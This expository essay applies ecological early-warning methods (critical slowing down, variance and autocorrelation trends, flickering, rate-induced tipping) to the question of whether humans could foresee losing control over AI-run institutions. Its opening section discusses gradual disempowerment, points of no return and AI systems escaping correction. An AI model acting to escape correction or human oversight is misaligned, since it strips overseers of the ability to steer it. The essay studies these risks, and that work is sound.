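# Early-warning signals of tipping points and the loss of human control over AI-run systems

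## Tipping points, human control and the argument for an early warning

A tipping point is a level of outside pressure at which a system's current stable state disappears or loses stability, so that the system moves to a different state. Researchers have looked for tipping points in lakes, fisheries, ice sheets, ocean currents and financial markets. They are hard to foresee because a system may look much the same until shortly before it shifts. In *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001) described early-warning signals as difficult to obtain. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) were more hopeful in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*. They argued that very different systems show similar symptoms near a tipping point, above all an increasingly slow recovery from small disturbances, which mathematicians call critical slowing down.

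The share of tasks and decisions that people hand over to AI, called delegation here, is growing. Some researchers fear that as delegation rises, people could lose the ability to steer the institutions they live under and not notice until it is too late. If that loss had a tipping point, the slowing that ecologists look for in lakes might also appear in ministries, companies or power grids, early enough for someone to act.

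### A lake with two stable states

A shallow lake can be clear, with plants covering the bottom, or turbid, full of algae and suspended mud. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) explains how each condition maintains itself. Plants hold the sediment down, take up nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that graze on algae. If a storm clouds a clear lake, these processes clear it again. This is a balancing feedback, which works against a disturbance. But if farms and sewage works keep adding nutrients, the water can become too dark for plants. Fish searching for food then stir up the bare mud and eat the grazers that have lost their shelter, so the water darkens further and more plants die. This is a reinforcing feedback, in which a change causes more change in the same direction.

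Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, put a number on the difference. They follow a small change Δx once around the feedback loop and write

Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t),

where g is the loop gain. With g = 0.5 the change halves on every round and soon dies out. With g = 1.2 it grows by a fifth each time. They reserve the term "tipping point" for cases with three properties: a reinforcing feedback strong enough to keep itself going, a threshold, and persistence, meaning that the system does not return by itself once the pressure eases.

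A small model from Scheffer and colleagues contains all of this in one line:

dx/dt = a − bx + r · xᵖ / (xᵖ + hᵖ)

Here x is the turbidity of the water, a is the inflow of nutrients, b is the rate at which nutrients leave, and r is the strength of recycling inside the lake. Recycling switches on around x = h, and p sets how steeply it increases. The lake can have two stable states only if recycling, at its steepest, increases faster with x than removal does.

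With b = r = h = 1, p = 8 and an inflow of a = 0.5, the model lake has a clear state at x ≈ 0.50 and a turbid one at x ≈ 1.45, separated by an unstable balance at x = 1. A lake that starts below this boundary ends up clear, and one that starts above it ends up turbid. Each of these ranges is a basin of attraction, the set of starting conditions from which a system settles into a given stable state. If the inflow rises to 0.6, the clear lake becomes only a little murkier, at x ≈ 0.62, but the boundary falls to about 0.90, so the margin between them shrinks from 0.50 to 0.28. At the tipping point, a ≈ 0.66, the clear state and the boundary meet and disappear, and the lake turns turbid. Returning the inflow to 0.6 or even 0.5 does not clear it, because the turbid state survives until the inflow falls to about 0.39. Reversing the shift takes a larger change in inflow than causing it did, a property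 called hysteresis.

This is often pictured as a ball in a valley. The ball is the lake's present condition, the valley is its basin of attraction, and the ridge is the boundary with the next valley. Rising pressure makes the valley smaller and shallower while the ball hardly moves. A push that was once harmless can then send the ball over the ridge, and at the tipping point the valley disappears. The ball also rolls back more slowly in a shallow valley, and the early-warning method depends entirely on this slower recovery.

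Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands seems to have behaved much like the model. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007), in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes from Eutrophication*, found that the lake's underwater plants vanished in the late 1960s at phosphorus levels above 0.20 milligrams per litre and returned only below 0.10. Managers cut the inflow of phosphorus by about two thirds in 1979, but the whole lake did not become clear again until 1996, after commercial fishing had reduced the number of bream stirring up the lake bed. Ibelings and colleagues add that field data alone cannot formally prove cause and effect.

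Even for lakes, though, the theory is in dispute. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, compared data from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States with simulated lakes, some with two stable states and some with only one. The real lakes resembled the simulations with one. In five-year averages, nutrients explained more than 80 percent of the variation in chlorophyll, a measure of algae, with no sign of two separate groups. This may be compatible with the evidence from Lake Veluwe, where chlorophyll fell promptly after 1979 but mud kept the water murky, so a study of chlorophyll alone would have missed the hysteresis. Still, if ecologists disagree about shallow lakes, the standard example of alternative stable states, after decades of measurements, we can't assume that an institution has a tipping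 point.

### Losing control suddenly or by degrees

Loss of human control means that people can no longer correct, redirect or replace the AI systems running something, whether one power grid or most of an economy. Engineers use "loss of control" more narrowly, for a machine that its controller no longer keeps stable. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) showed that critical slowing down can warn of this kind of instability.

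"Loss of control" has no settled meaning in writing on AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that they differ on, among other things, whether people could regain control. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, uses the term for cases with no clear path back to control, while the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply this. For an early warning, it helps to distinguish losing control from being unable to regain it, since people might lose control of a system one week and recover it the next.

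Humans might lose control suddenly, if a single system escapes correction, or gradually, as institutions stop depending on people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) similarly distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. On the decisive pathway, the catastrophe results from one abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative pathway, many smaller harms weaken society's resilience until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, years of deepfakes, surveillance, mass unemployment and insecure household devices have left societies fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, markets crash, and governments busy with crises at home cannot organise a joint response.

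An existential catastrophe is different from a loss of human control, and even the accumulative pathway to one ends abruptly. But on that pathway, as in the model lake, a basin of attraction shrinks for years before a moderate shock pushes the system out of it, so ecologists' methods look as if they might apply. The resemblance comes from a thought experiment, however. Kasirzadeh calls for monitoring to detect early-warning signals, but also lists how to identify them among the open questions.

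A sudden loss of control can also follow a slow build-up. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems already have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and capabilities that a malfunction alone would cause a loss of control. Recovery may not slow during that build-up, however, because permissions can accumulate without making any single error harder to fix.

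*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how humans could lose control gradually. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well, they argue, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems cannot run without people. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its citizens productive, and one that needs human soldiers must reckon with the possibility that they will refuse orders. Those reasons weaken if AI does the work. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, because firms and states that keep people in charge lose ground to competitors that do not.

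Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed the loss of control, they might fail to stop it, because the remedies tend to move the problem elsewhere. For example, taxing AI profits to pay every citizen an income would protect people economically but leave them dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state with oil-rich ones, which can ignore their citizens because their revenue comes from oil. Economic growth may also be high throughout, which would hide the change. In the milder version of the outcome, citizens still vote and politicians still sign laws, but AI systems do much of the work of drafting laws and carrying them out, and oversight boards struggle to exercise real control.

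This chain of incentives is plausible, and several of its links are reinforcing feedbacks, but it does not establish that there is a tipping point. Human influence could decline smoothly as delegation increases, with no sudden drop at any level, and the result could be just as bad. Kulveit and colleagues leave the question open. They include the location of any tipping points among their research questions, and early-warning indicators for dangerous feedback loops among the tools to be developed.

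### The point of no return

A warning is useful only while people can still act on it. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020), a forum post, argues that the date that matters is the day people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which might come years before any AI system holds political power. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, weak and narrow AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. Kokotajlo also allows that people may lose their influence gradually over several years rather than on a single day.

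The point of no return for human control is the last moment at which available actions could still restore it. Imagine a benefits agency that lets an AI system decide all claims, while the minister keeps the legal power to switch the system off. Training new caseworkers takes three years and requires experienced caseworkers to teach them, the last of whom retires in March. In April the agency still pays every claim on time, and the minister still has the power to switch the system off. But doing so would now stop the payments, because nobody is left who could make them or train others to. If there is no other source of teachers, the point of no return was in March, though none of the agency's published figures would have changed.

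The essay *Disempowerment spirals* describes the same sequence in a city taken over by organised crime. The gang intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, so each gain weakens the people who could have reversed it. The essay predicts that the point of no return will come well before the city is helpless, but concedes that observers usually cannot tell when it passed.

The point of no return can come before or after the tipping point. It comes before if the pressure has momentum and every remedy takes years to work, so that the system will tip whatever anyone does. It can come after because, as Abrams and colleagues note, a slow system may briefly overshoot its tipping point without a lasting shift if the pressure drops soon enough. Even a long-lasting shift can sometimes be reversed, as when managers restored clear water to Lake Veluwe after more than two decades of turbidity.

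### Five premises

Applying the method from lakes to AI-run systems would mean treating delegation as the pressure and people's ability to steer as the state of the system. A small disturbance would be an error or a bad decision by an AI system, and the recovery time would be how long people take to correct it. The argument for an early warning needs five premises and fails if any of them is false. If the premises were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about one third. Even if the argument fails, people could still lose control without any warning.

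1. Human control has a tipping point. There are feedbacks that could produce one. Staff who seldom check an AI system's work get worse at checking it, for instance, which gives their managers a reason to delegate more. But a feedback is not enough. Abrams and colleagues point out that the spread of smartphones had network effects and lock-in and yet no sharp threshold, and delegation might spread in the same way.

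2. The system approaches the tipping point slowly compared with its recovery time. If people need a month to correct an error and delegation doubles within that month, nobody can observe recovery getting slower. Abrams and colleagues add that shifts due to very rapid change, or to random shocks, come without critical slowing down. A system that escaped correction overnight would therefore give no warning of this kind.

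3. Something measurable carries the slowing. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) contains models in which fast, stable variables dominate what an observer sees and mask the weakening until very near the tipping point. An agency might fix its routine errors as quickly as ever while it was losing the ability to change what the AI system aims at.

4. Observers can tell the signal from noise at a tolerable rate of false alarms. Every alarm would ask people to interrupt something that appears to work, and after a few needless interruptions they might ignore the next alarm. Even outside AI, Abrams and colleagues report, researchers have trouble separating real warnings from noise, and the period in which a signal is detectable can be short.

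5. An alarm leaves time, and someone able to act. The time in question is the lead time, from the alarm to the point of no return. As for the someone, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* lists among the gaps in current planning that no clear thresholds exist for when such an incident should set off an emergency response. An alarm could also reach people who have the authority to respond and no longer have the means, like the minister in April.

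## How recovery slows before a tipping point, and the traces it leaves in data

One of the simplest equations with a tipping point is enough to show why recovery slows as that point approaches:

dx/dt = μ − x²

Here x is the state of the system, and μ is how much further the outside pressure can rise before the tipping point. The system is in balance where dx/dt is zero, at x = √μ and x = −√μ. From any point above −√μ, x moves towards √μ, which is the stable state. Below −√μ, x falls without limit, so −√μ is the edge of the basin of attraction. At μ = 0 the stable state and the edge meet, and once μ is negative, x falls from every starting point.

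### Why recovery slows

Suppose a small push moves the system to x = √μ + y. Substituting this into the equation gives

dy/dt = μ − (√μ + y)² = −2√μ · y − y²

If y is small, y² is far smaller, and leaving it out changes little. What remains is

dy/dt = −λy, with λ = 2√μ

The solution is y(t) = y(0) · e^(−λt), so the disturbance decays exponentially at the recovery rate λ. At μ = 1 the recovery rate is 2, and the disturbance halves in 0.35 units of time. At μ = 0.25 the rate is 1 and halving takes 0.69 units. At μ = 0.04 the rate is 0.4 and halving takes 1.73 units. At the tipping point, λ is zero.

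The distance from the stable state to the edge of the basin is 2√μ, which equals the recovery rate. An observer can therefore measure that distance by timing recoveries close to the present state, without going near the edge. The exact equality is specific to this equation, but Scheffer and colleagues note that in more realistic models the recovery rate also falls steadily as the basin shrinks, often nearly in proportion.

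Because the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of μ, it halves only after μ has lost three quarters of its value. Slowing therefore begins far from the tipping point, but much of it comes late. The model lake described earlier behaves in the same way. Its recovery rate is 0.93 at a nutrient inflow of 0.5, 0.73 at 0.6 and 0.35 at 0.65, and it reaches zero at about 0.66. The first 0.10 of extra inflow lowers the rate by about a fifth, and the next 0.06 lowers it to zero. The lake follows this pattern because systems approaching this kind of tipping point, which mathematicians call a fold or saddle-node bifurcation, all behave alike close to it, as Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*.

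Physicists knew of critical slowing down long before ecologists did. In *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) trace it to work on magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. They credit Wissel with applying the idea in 1984 to systems such as animal populations, where recovery time grows as 1/λ. In 2009, Scheffer and colleagues described how the slowing should appear in records of systems that nobody has deliberately disturbed.

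### What random shocks add

Real systems are never left alone. Weather, accidents and chance keep pushing them, and the early-warning indicators use these pushes in place of an experiment. Adding random shocks of size σ to the equation for y gives

dy/dt = −λy + σ · η(t)

where η(t) is white noise, a stream of shocks that are unrelated to one another. The variance V of y, its average squared distance from the stable state, then follows from a simple balance. The shocks add σ² to the variance in each unit of time. Recovery shrinks every deviation at the rate λ, and so shrinks its square at the rate 2λ, which removes 2λV. The variance settles where gain and loss are equal:

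V = σ² / (2λ)

The lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the one before it, follows just as directly. Between two measurements a time Δt apart, a fraction e^(−λΔt) of the old deviation survives, and everything else in the new measurement comes from fresh shocks. The autocorrelation ρ equals the surviving fraction:

ρ = e^(−λΔt)

With measurements one unit of time apart, the two formulas give:

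| Recovery rate λ | Distance to the tipping point μ | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance | Variance compared with the first row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.5 σ² | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.61 | σ² | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 5 σ² | 10 |

Between the top row and the bottom row, the pressure moves 99 percent of the way to the tipping point. The tenfold rise in variance is a strong signal, but it appears only when the pressure has almost reached that point.

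Scheffer and colleagues simulated a harvested population to illustrate the same pattern. At a harvest rate of 1, far from the tipping point at about 2.604, the population's standard deviation (the square root of the variance) was 0.016 and its autocorrelation was 0.76. At a rate of 2.6, just short of the tipping point, the standard deviation was 0.091 and the autocorrelation was 0.90.

The formulas hold only while the shocks are small compared with the basin. When σ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the standard deviation is 0.07 and the edge of the basin is 1 unit away. At λ = 0.1 the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.22, but the edge is now only 0.1 away, so a shock would almost certainly have pushed the system over it already. Nobody will therefore observe the infinite variance that the formula predicts at the tipping point.

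Variance has a further weakness, because it depends on σ as well as on λ. If the weather becomes stormier, a lake's variance rises even though the lake recovers as fast as ever. The autocorrelation formula contains no σ, so researchers usually look for variance and autocorrelation to rise together, as Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*.

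Autocorrelation depends instead on how often someone measures the system. A system with λ = 1 has an autocorrelation of 0.37 if the measurements are one unit apart and 0.90 if they are a tenth of a unit apart, though its stability is the same. *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* (Lenton, Livina and colleagues, 2012) therefore treats only an upward trend as a warning, not a high value by itself. Measuring too seldom is worse, because it can hide the trend. With measurements five units apart, the three rows of the table would have autocorrelations of 0.01, 0.08 and 0.61, and the first halving of the recovery rate would be practically invisible.

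### From a record to an indicator

Getting a warning from a data record takes several steps, each of which involves choices. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) demonstrates them on simulated data, so it was known when the collapse happened. In the simulation, the harvest rose slowly over 1,000 time steps, and the population collapsed at about step 970. The steps below use the paper's settings.

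1. Keep only the data from before the shift, evenly spaced in time. They used the first 970 points.
2. Remove the trend. They drew a smooth curve through the data and subtracted it, which left the fluctuations around the curve.
3. Slide a window along the fluctuations and compute the variance and the autocorrelation inside it at each position. Their window covered 485 points, half of the record.
4. Measure how consistently each indicator rises, using Kendall's τ. This compares every pair of indicator values and takes the share of pairs in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. For the values 0.37, 0.45, 0.41 and 0.60, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so τ is 4/6, or about 0.67. A value of 1 means an unbroken rise.
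5. Compare τ with what chance produces. They fitted a simple statistical model without a tipping point to the fluctuations, generated 1,000 artificial series from it, and counted how many had a τ as high as the real one.

Autocorrelation rose strongly, with a τ of 0.94 that at most one artificial series in a thousand matched. The standard deviation also rose, but about 7 percent of the artificial series matched its trend, which misses the usual 5 percent standard. Skewness measures how lopsided the data are. Scheffer and colleagues expected it to change because a system moves slowly near the basin's edge and so lingers there, but its trend was no stronger than chance. Only one of the three indicators showed a clear trend, even though the simulation was long, clean and certain to end in a collapse.

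A small share in step 5 means only that a stable process of the kind simulated would rarely produce such a trend. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, stress that if one artificial series in a thousand matches the real one, this does not make a tipping point 99.9 percent likely.

### How the analysis can create or hide a rise

A trend left in the data can look like slow recovery. If values drift upwards within a window, the early points lie below the window's average and the late points lie above it, so neighbouring points resemble each other whatever the recovery rate is. If the drift steepens towards the end of the record, the autocorrelation will rise even if λ stays constant.

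Removing too much from the data is just as harmful. A very flexible curve follows the system's slow fluctuations as well as its trend, so subtracting the curve also removes the fluctuations that the method is meant to detect. When Dakos and colleagues made their curve too flexible in the 2012 simulation, the standard deviation fell instead of rising.

With real data, nobody knows the right curve in advance. Lenton and colleagues analysed a Greenland ice-core record of 132 points that ends just before an abrupt warming about 14,800 years ago. Autocorrelation rose or fell depending on the length of the window and the smoothness of the curve. In an Antarctic record, autocorrelation rose over a wide range of settings and fell only with very smooth curves, which visibly failed to follow the data. But detrended fluctuation analysis, a related measure of slow fluctuations, declined in the same record.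 An analyst who reported only one setting or one measure could have concluded in good faith either that there was a warning or that there was none.

The length of the window has a similar effect. Short windows contain few points, so their estimates are noisy. Long windows average over periods in which the system's stability has changed. They also overlap heavily, so successive indicator values share most of their data and tend to drift up or down together. Chen and colleagues simulated 400 series of a harvested population under constant conditions, where any trend is accidental. Strong trends appeared more often with long windows. A τ at the 90th percentile with a window of 5 percent of the record was only at the 60th percentile with a window of 50 percent. Chen and colleagues recommend short windows where the data allow it, along with a modified Mann–Kendall trend test that corrects for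 the overlap and needs no artificial series.

Clarke and colleagues measured how much the choice of window matters by simulating systems that were approaching a tipping point and others that were not. When the system responded more than about a hundred times faster than the pressure changed, most window lengths separated the two groups. When it responded about ten times faster, only a well-chosen window did, and when it responded more slowly than that, no window did.

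The obvious safeguard is to fix the analysis settings before looking at the result, then report how the result changes when the settings vary. In their 2024 review, Dakos and colleagues concede that it is unclear to what extent researchers in this field have chosen, knowingly or not, the analysis that gave them a significant result.

### How many measurements an estimate needs

For the simple process described here, the standard error of an estimated autocorrelation, the typical size of its random error, is approximately

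√((1 − ρ²) / n)

where n is the number of measurements in the window. With a true autocorrelation of 0.6 and 100 measurements, the error is 0.08. With seven measurements it is 0.30, and even that figure is rough, because the formula is an approximation for large samples.

When the recovery rate halves from 1 to 0.5, the autocorrelation in the table rises by 0.24. Seven measurements are too few to detect this rise, because the random error is larger than the rise itself. Two separate windows of 100 measurements are barely enough to detect it, because the difference between them has an error of about 0.12, half the size of the rise. An office that produces one relevant figure a month would need more than eight years to fill one window of 100 and more than sixteen to fill two.

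Chen and colleagues found the same problem in simulation. They took 400 series of 20,000 measurements each, all moving towards a tipping point, and removed measurements to make the records sparser. With 2,000 measurements or more, most values of τ were positive, as they should be. With 200 or fewer, positive and negative values were about equally common, as in pure noise. The test was severe because the harvest rate rose only from 0.6 to 1.1, far below the tipping point at 2.60. Slowing is stronger closer to the tipping point, so a shorter record might be enough there.

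Small samples can reverse the apparent trend in an indicator. *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* reports an experiment in which researchers warmed populations in steps and measured them every three days up to day 60, when they expected a tipping point. Indicators often fell when calculated with thirty-day windows, which left only ten observations, but not with windows of six or fifteen days. The researchers suspected that the thirty-day results were unreliable.

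### Flickering

Every formula so far applies to small shocks, which leave the system close to one stable state. Flickering instead occurs when a system has two stable states under the same pressure and the shocks are strong enough to push it back and forth between them.

As the inflow to the model lake rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the shock needed to turn clear water turbid shrinks from 0.50 to 0.28, while the shock needed to clear it again grows from about 0.45 to 0.67. A lake flickering between the two states therefore turns turbid more often and stays turbid longer, until it no longer clears.

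Dakos and colleagues also simulated this in 2012, by making the random shocks to their harvested population five times as strong. Over 10,000 time steps, the population began to drop into its overexploited state and recover, and it did so more and more often after about step 2,000. Its standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 and then fell, because by then the population spent nearly all its time in the overexploited state. This fall was a sign that the shift was almost complete. Autocorrelation was little help because it stayed close to 1 throughout.

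Flickering is easier to recognise from the distribution of the data than from a trend. A histogram of a flickering lake's turbidity has two peaks, one for clear water and one for turbid, with few measurements in between. Seasonal changes can also produce two peaks, so the analyst has to remove the seasonal cycle from the data first.

Two genuine peaks mean that a shift is already possible, because the other stable state exists and ordinary shocks are large enough to push the system into it. Dakos and colleagues therefore wrote in 2012 that methods for detecting flickering are not, strictly speaking, early warnings. There may still be time to act, though, because a system can flicker for years before it settles, as Lake Erhai in China appears to have done.

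### Testing recovery with a deliberate push

The most direct way to find the recovery rate, λ, is to disturb the system slightly and time its return. If the push moves the system by 10 units and 3.7 units of that displacement remain after one unit of time, then λ = ln(10/3.7) ≈ 1. If 9 units remain, λ is about 0.1. This test doesn't require a long record or an assumption about the size of natural shocks, because the experimenter knows the size of the push.

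Scheffer and colleagues argue that such tests can be safe, since only the speed of return near the stable state matters and the push can be very small. In a large system, the push can also be local. In models of a species scattered over many patches of habitat, recovery from a local disturbance slowed as the whole species approached extinction.

Scheffer and colleagues call systematic tests impractical or impossible for most natural systems. Dakos and colleagues add in their 2024 review that the experimenter needs a clearly defined disturbance and has to know when the system is back in balance, and that either can be unclear outside a laboratory.

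The push must also be large enough to stand out from the natural fluctuations but small compared with the distance to the edge of the basin. In the simple equation with σ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.07 and the edge is 1 unit away, so a push can easily meet both conditions. At λ = 0.2, the standard deviation grows to 0.16 and the edge is only 0.2 away. It is then hard to make a single push both detectable and safe, although averaging over many smaller pushes would help if there were time. These tests work best well before the tipping point, so it makes sense to start them early and repeat them.

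The measured speed of recovery also depends on what the push disturbs. A harmless error planted in an office, for example, tests only the routine checks that catch such errors, and those checks can stay fast while slower kinds of correction weaken.

### What newer methods add

Several newer methods are meant to extract more information from the data, but each relies on additional assumptions. One uses measurements from many places at once instead of a long record. Clarke and colleagues simulated a system with ten linked locations and computed the variance across them at a single moment. When the links were weak, this variance still gave some warning if the pressure changed about as fast as the system could respond. For indicators computed over time to work, the pressure had to change roughly ten times more slowly. When the links were strong, the warning vanished because the locations moved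 together, which in effect left no separate cases to compare.

Researchers also use trained classifiers instead of hand-picked indicators. They simulate many time series, some of which approach a tipping point, train a neural network to distinguish those from the rest, and then apply it to real data. Because different systems slow down in similar ways, simulations can supply the training examples that real records are too scarce to provide. According to the 2024 review by Dakos and colleagues, such networks have outperformed variance and autocorrelation in a range of simulated and real cases, and have also identified which type of tipping point was approaching. But their reliability depends on how closely the real system resembles the simulated ones, which is hard to check for a system nobody has yet seen tip.

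A third approach is to forecast where the tipping point lies. In the simple equation λ equals 2√μ, so the variance σ²/(2λ) is proportional to 1/√μ. As μ falls toward zero, the variance grows slowly at first and then ever more steeply. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, fits both a curve of this type and a straight line to the variance as the pressure changes. If the curve fits much better than the line at three successive levels of pressure, the method raises an alarm. The forecast tipping point is the level of pressure at which the fitted curve becomes infinite.

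In simulations of five systems with tipping points or similar thresholds, the method raised an alarm beforehand in at least 93% of runs. It raised none in 200 runs of two systems without a threshold. In one of those two, the shocks simply grew stronger. Kendall's τ for the variance still averaged 0.87 there, higher than in any system with a threshold, so a high τ alone is very weak evidence of an approaching threshold.

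The forecasts of the tipping point's location were much less accurate. Masuda counted a forecast as close if it missed by no more than a tenth of the distance between the starting pressure and the true threshold. Between 21 and 91 percent of forecasts were that close, depending on the system and the kind of noise. In the system Masuda examined in most detail, the runs with the earliest alarms had the worst forecasts, which placed the tipping point well before its true position.

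The method assumes that the pressure changes evenly or that the analyst knows how it changes, and that shocks do not grow in a way that imitates the curve. The tests used 100 measurements at each of up to 50 levels of pressure. In the simulations without a threshold, shocks made the variance rise in a straight line, which is the alternative the method tests for. An accelerating rise would be a harder test. Masuda did not apply the method to real data, because experimental evidence that variance grows this way near real tipping points is still limited.

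## When a shift comes without a signal, and a signal without a shift

Critical slowing down precedes one kind of shift, in which slowly rising pressure weakens a stable state until it disappears. Systems also shift abruptly for other reasons, and recovery can slow when no abrupt shift is coming. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, sorted the ecological literature by these combinations and found that most research had concentrated on cases in which the slowing and the shift occur together. They argue that researchers must establish that a system is one of these cases before using slowing as a warning.

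### Shocks that carry a system out of its basin

In the equation dx/dt = μ − x² with μ = 1, the stable state is at x = 1 and the edge of its basin is at x = −1. A shock that lowers x by 2.1 pushes the system past that edge. The recovery rate was 2 all along, so measuring it would have given no warning. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues call this noise-induced tipping in *Tipping points in open systems* (2011) and regard it as intrinsically unpredictable.

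Many small shocks can do the same if enough of them happen to push in one direction. Kramers' formula, an approximation from physics, gives the average wait before that happens:

T ≈ (π / √μ) · exp(8μ^(3/2) / (3σ²))

With μ = 1 and shocks of size σ = 0.5, the average wait for a shift is about 135,000 units of time. Raising σ to 0.6 cuts the wait to about 5,200 but leaves the recovery rate at exactly 2.

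Rising pressure shortens the wait even more. If μ falls from 1 to 0.5 while σ stays at 0.5, the recovery rate drops only from 2 to 1.4, but the average wait drops from 135,000 units to about 190. A system that is losing stability will therefore often shift well before its tipping point. Some early warnings can detect this growing risk, as Dakos and colleagues note in their 2024 review, but the date of the shift is still a matter of chance.

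Some abrupt climate changes during the last ice age may have come without a warning signal. According to Boettiger and colleagues, Ditlevsen and Johnsen found no slowing before 25 such changes in ice-core records and attributed the changes to random fluctuations, though a later analysis contradicted this.

### Pressure that changes too fast

Some systems can adapt to any level of pressure within a range, but only if the pressure changes slowly enough. When it changes too fast, the stable state moves and the system falls too far behind it, which Ashwin and colleagues call rate-induced tipping. Delegation to AI might work this way if staff could adjust to any amount of it given time, but not to a rapid increase.

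Suppose the pressure moves the stable state and the edge of the basin upwards together at speed r, so that the distance between them never changes. If z is the system's position relative to the midpoint between them, one of the examples from Ashwin and colleagues becomes

dz/dt = μ − r − z²

Increasing the speed of change r has the same effect as reducing μ. With μ = 1 and r = 0, the system rests at z = 1. At r = 0.75, it lags at z = 0.5. At any speed above 1, it leaves the basin, even though a stable state with a recovery rate of 2 would exist at every moment if the pressure stopped changing.

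Whether there is a warning depends on how the speed r changes. If r rises slowly from 0 to 1, the recovery rate of the trailing system, 2√(μ − r), falls gradually to zero and the usual indicators should rise. Ashwin and colleagues expect such cases to be predictable. But if r jumps from 0 to 1.1, the system crosses the edge after about eight units of time. Taking one measurement per unit would give about eight measurements, far too few to detect a trend.

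The critical speed can be very sharply defined. In a simple model of the Earth's heat balance, Ashwin and colleagues smoothly changed the settings that govern how much sunlight the planet reflects, moving from one stable climate to another. The temperature strayed and came back when the change ran at a rate of 0.18 per year, but it ran away at 0.19.

Rapid change can also hide an ordinary tipping point if the system responds too slowly, as in the simulations by Clarke and colleagues. In *No warning for slow transitions*, van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021) expect similar difficulties with parts of the climate system, which respond slowly compared with how fast people are changing the climate.

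### A boundary that moves past the system

A system can leave its basin because a large shock pushes it over the boundary, or because rapidly changing pressure shifts the boundary past it. The second can happen even while the system is recovering. Suppose a storm leaves the model lake at a turbidity of 0.95 while the nutrient inflow is 0.5. The boundary is at 1.00, so the lake will clear. But if the inflow jumps to 0.6 while the turbidity is still 0.95, the boundary falls to 0.90 and the lake will turn turbid. The clear state still exists, and its recovery rate has fallen only from 0.93 to 0.73.

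Variance and autocorrelation reflect how steep the valley is around the stable state. They indicate how far away the boundary is only if the valley flattens as the boundary gets closer, as it does when pressure rises slowly towards a tipping point.

Boettiger and colleagues describe vegetation models in which, once rainfall passes a certain level, a shift at one location spreads until the whole landscape has changed. That level may be far from the one at which any single location would tip by itself, so the landscape as a whole doesn't first become slower to recover from disturbances.

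### Slowing that the usual indicators miss

Even when a system approaches a tipping point slowly, the measurements may show no warning. For example, a system might have two independent parts, one whose recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.1 and one whose rate stays at 2. An observer who measures only the second part will see variance and autocorrelation stay constant, at σ²/4 and 0.14.

*Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) describes such collapses in fairly simple ecological models. In one model of juvenile animals, adults and predators, variance and autocorrelation rose before the collapse when random shocks hit only the juveniles, but only in the juvenile numbers. When the same shocks hit all three groups, neither indicator rose. Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that a reliable forecast requires detailed knowledge of the approaching tipping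 point, which people often gain only after the collapse.

Chaotic systems fluctuate irregularly even without random shocks, because tiny differences between two starting points keep growing. They have no resting state to return to, so they have no recovery rate in the sense used so far. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model by Hastings and Wysham of a three-species food chain spread over six patches of habitat. A small increase in environmental randomness wiped out the top predator, and neither the variance nor the skewness of any species changed beforehand. In a model by Schreiber, growing predation eventually wiped out a chaotic prey population. The population's autocorrelation rose as the threshold approached, but its variance fell.

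Warnings are sometimes possible even in chaotic systems. Evers, Borsboom and colleagues (2024), in *Early warning signals of complex critical transitions in deterministic dynamics*, simulated sixteen transitions, many of them chaotic, in a model of four competing species. They scored each indicator on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The sudden disappearance of chaos was easy to anticipate, but its gradual onset through increasingly complex cycles was hard to anticipate. The best indicator, which measures the strength of the dominant rhythm in the data, scored at least 0.9 for nearly every transition. Many other indicators rose before some transitions and fell before others, so an analyst who looked only for a rise would have missed warnings.

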